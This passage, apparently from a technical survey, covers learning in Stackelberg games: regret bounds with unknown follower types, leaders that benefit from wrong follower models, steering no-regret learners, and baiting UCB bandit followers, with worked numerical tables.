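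Their algorithm first explores until it has estimated the probabilities well enough to predict any plan's value to within about $\delta$. It then computes a nearly optimal commitment for the estimated game and uses it in all remaining episodes. Exploration takes a number of episodes proportional to $1/\delta^2$, and afterwards the leader loses about $\delta$ per episode. Up to constants, the total regret is $1/\delta^2 + \delta T$, which is smallest when $\delta$ is proportional to $T^{-1/3}$ and is then of order $T^{2/3}$. Gan and colleagues cite a matching lower bound from earlier work on a leader that controls only information.

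The follower has to cooperate, because a tiny error in the probabilities can produce a plan that it would not otherwise obey, as at the tie in the first game. Gan and colleagues therefore allow plans under which the follower could gain up to $\delta$ by disobeying, and assume that it obeys and reports truthfully anyway. The follower's regret is also of order $T^{2/3}$, so its average incentive to disobey per episode shrinks over time. Both players must also find out the state and the full history after every period.

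The constants in the regret bound are large. With ten states, two actions per player, ten periods and no observations before the end of each period, the bound is about $860\,T^{2/3}$, ignoring logarithms. The total reward in an episode is at most 10, so the bound is trivial until $T$ exceeds about 640,000.

### Followers of unknown type

A leader may also face a different follower each round. In a Bayesian Stackelberg game, the follower's type determines its payoffs and is drawn at random from a fixed distribution. Earlier work, including *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (2025), assumed that the leader knows every type's payoffs and only has to learn how common each type is. Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues (2026) drop this assumption in *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types*. Their result depends on whether the leader learns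 the follower's type after each round.

The three-action game from the previous section illustrates the difference. The leader gets a payoff of 1 only if the follower plays M. Suppose the follower's payoff from M is 2.002, so that M is a best response only when $p$ lies in an interval of width 0.001 around 1/3. The follower plays A below the interval and B above it, so a leader that does not know the payoffs can halve its search range in each round and find the interval in about ten rounds.

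If there is also a second, equally common type with the payoffs of A and B swapped, the leader sees A half the time and B half the time on either side of the interval, so it can no longer infer from the actions which way to move. It may have to try about a thousand mixtures. If it also learns the types, it can go back to halving the range.

Bollini and colleagues prove that this search can be impractical. If the follower's payoffs take $L$ bits to write down, there are games with a fixed number of actions and types in which any algorithm that receives only actions as feedback has regret of order $2^{2L}$ after a similar number of rounds. For 32-bit payoffs, that is about $10^{19}$.

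When the leader learns the types, their algorithm achieves regret of order $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors. It works in epochs, halving the permitted error each time. In each epoch it estimates how common the types are, sets aside the rare ones, works out which action each remaining type takes in response to each mixture, and discards mixtures that are clearly too poor. The regret can still grow exponentially with the number of leader actions, and earlier work showed that this is unavoidable even with a single type.

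### When a wrong model costs the leader less

Salinas-Rodriguez, Rogers and Li show in *When the Correct Model Fails* that a leader in a linear-quadratic game can do better with a wrong model of the follower than with the correct one. In their open-loop example, the leader announces a schedule for five periods and replaces it after three. The leader's total cost is 1,493.9 if it knows the follower's true costs, and 1,390.6 if it wrongly believes that the follower's cost of effort is low.

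The announcement explains this. The state starts at 7.6, and both players want it near zero. The mistaken leader announces that it will do little at first and later push the state slightly upward, so the follower's first effort is 13.4 instead of 7.5. After three periods the leader discards the schedule and starts pushing the state down. The printed actions are enough to calculate the cost of keeping the original schedules.

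| | Correct model | Wrong model |
|---|---|---|
| Leader keeps its announced schedule | about 1,646 | about 1,925 |
| Leader replaces it after three periods | 1,494 | 1,391 |

A leader that keeps to its announced schedule does better with the correct model. A leader with the wrong model gains only because the follower believed a schedule that the leader then abandoned. A follower that expected this would have worked less.

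In their feedback example, the cost falls from 347.2 to 299.4 without the leader breaking any promise. The mistaken leader expects the follower to do the work and does almost nothing itself, so the follower does more. The leader in the lake example would have gained by committing to do less later, and the false belief in this example has the same effect as such a commitment.

Salinas-Rodriguez and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations of two vehicles avoiding each other over 20 periods. The follower tracked, avoided or ignored the leader. Wrong models sometimes gave the lowest cost when the follower tracked or avoided the leader, but never when it ignored the leader. On average, the correct model came closest to the best result, and the wrong ones gave considerably higher costs.

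### Followers who learn from experience

Now suppose the players repeat a one-shot game, and the follower does not observe the leader's strategy but adjusts its play based on past payoffs. A common standard for such a follower is no regret, which means that its average payoff falls short of what the best single action in hindsight would have earned by an amount that shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows.

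*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) proves that a leader can secure almost its Stackelberg value $V$ per round against any such follower, provided none of the follower's actions is weakly dominated. The leader plays the optimal mixture every round, shifted slightly so that the intended response is strictly best. The follower then chooses other actions in only a vanishing share of rounds. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) extends the guarantee to followers with private information. The guarantee fails with two or more learners, and *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example in which the leader earns strictly less than its Stackelberg value.

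The leader can sometimes do much better than $V$. In this version of an example by Deng and colleagues, the leader picks the row and its payoff is listed first.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value is 0. If the follower plays Right, the leader gains only by playing Bottom more than half the time, but then the follower prefers Middle. Now suppose the follower always plays the action with the highest total payoff so far, and the game lasts 1,000 rounds.

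| Rounds | Leader | Follower | Leader's payoff per round | Follower's totals for Left, Middle, Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 500 | Top | Left | 0 | 50, −500, 0 |
| 501 to 550 | Bottom | Left | 0 | 0, −450, 0 |
| 551 to 1,000 | Bottom | Right | 2 | −450, 0, 0 |

The leader averages 0.9. The first 500 rounds make Middle look so bad that the follower avoids it for the rest of the game, even though Middle is the best response to Bottom. The follower earns 0 in total, and no single action would have earned more, so it has no regret.

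A leader can steer followers in this way when they use common learning rules such as multiplicative weights, which raises the probability of actions with high past payoffs. Deng and colleagues call these rules mean-based because they give very little probability to an action whose total past payoff is well below another's. The follower's payoff totals act as a state that the leader controls.

Deng and colleagues also prove that the leader cannot beat $V$ in a constant-sum game, against a follower with only two actions, or against a follower with no swap regret. A follower has no swap regret if it could not have gained by replacing every use of one action with another action. In the example, the follower would have earned 450 more by playing Middle every time it played Right.

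Computing the best way to steer a learning follower is hard, even for a leader that knows both payoff tables and the follower's exact learning rule. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always come within a certain constant per round of the payoff from the best sequence of single actions, even if the algorithm may use mixtures. Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman had proved this in 2025 for multiplicative weights and a leader restricted to single actions. The new result covers all mean-based rules that drop inferior actions quickly enough.

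The proof turns the problem of finding a large set of points in a network, no two of which are linked, into a game. The leader spends some rounds activating a point and later collects a reward from it. Extra follower actions limit the reward if the leader activates linked points, so the leader earns a lot only if it finds a large unlinked set. The number of actions in these games may grow with the number of rounds, so the result does not show that a small game with a fixed table is hard. In any of these games, the leader can still compute its Stackelberg mixture quickly and earn almost $V$, but gaining more by steering the follower is hard.

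Zero-sum games are again an easy case. If the leader plays a best response to the follower's current mixed strategy in every round, its total payoff falls short of the best possible by at most the follower's regret bound.

### A follower that runs a bandit algorithm

A bandit algorithm sees only the payoff of the action it took. UCB, a standard one, picks the action with the highest value of

$$\text{average payoff so far} + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{N}},$$

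where $t$ is the round and $N$ is how often it has tried that action. The second term is a bonus for actions it knows little about. Kocabay, Yalçın and Akkuş (2026), in *Optimism as a Vulnerability*, propose a two-phase plan against such a follower. The leader first makes one action look good, and then switches to a strategy that exploits the follower while its average for that action is still high.

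Their main test game lasts 200,000 rounds, with $c = 0.2$.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **Bait** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Exploit** | 1, 0.45 | 0, 0.55 |

The leader plays Bait until the follower has tried A about 1,000 times, and then plays Exploit. The follower continues to play A for about 3,500 more rounds, although B would now give it a higher payoff. When the follower tries B, the leader switches to its Stackelberg mixture for the rest of the game. The leader earns 150,188, compared with 95,009 for a leader that plays the Stackelberg mixture from the start.

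This is not a gain over the Stackelberg value, which is 10/11 per round, or 181,818 over the whole game. The baseline leader earns about half of that because it plays Exploit with probability exactly 10/11. At that probability, A and B give the follower the same expected payoff, so UCB does not favour A. If the leader played Exploit with probability 0.9, the follower's expected payoff would be 0.01 higher from A than from B. By the UCB formula, the follower would then play B fewer than 4,000 times, and the leader would earn about 177,000.

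Kocabay and colleagues prove that the leader beats its Stackelberg value if the trap lasts long enough to make up for what the leader loses on the bait. In this game the trap is too short, because the 3,500 rounds gain the leader about 320 over its Stackelberg value and the leader loses about 910 on the bait.

In random games with ten actions per player, the trap lasted two rounds, and the leader earned 2,107 over 20,000 rounds, compared with 9,897 for the baseline. In the main test game, a follower that restarted its learning whenever its payoff dropped sharply escaped the trap after three rounds.
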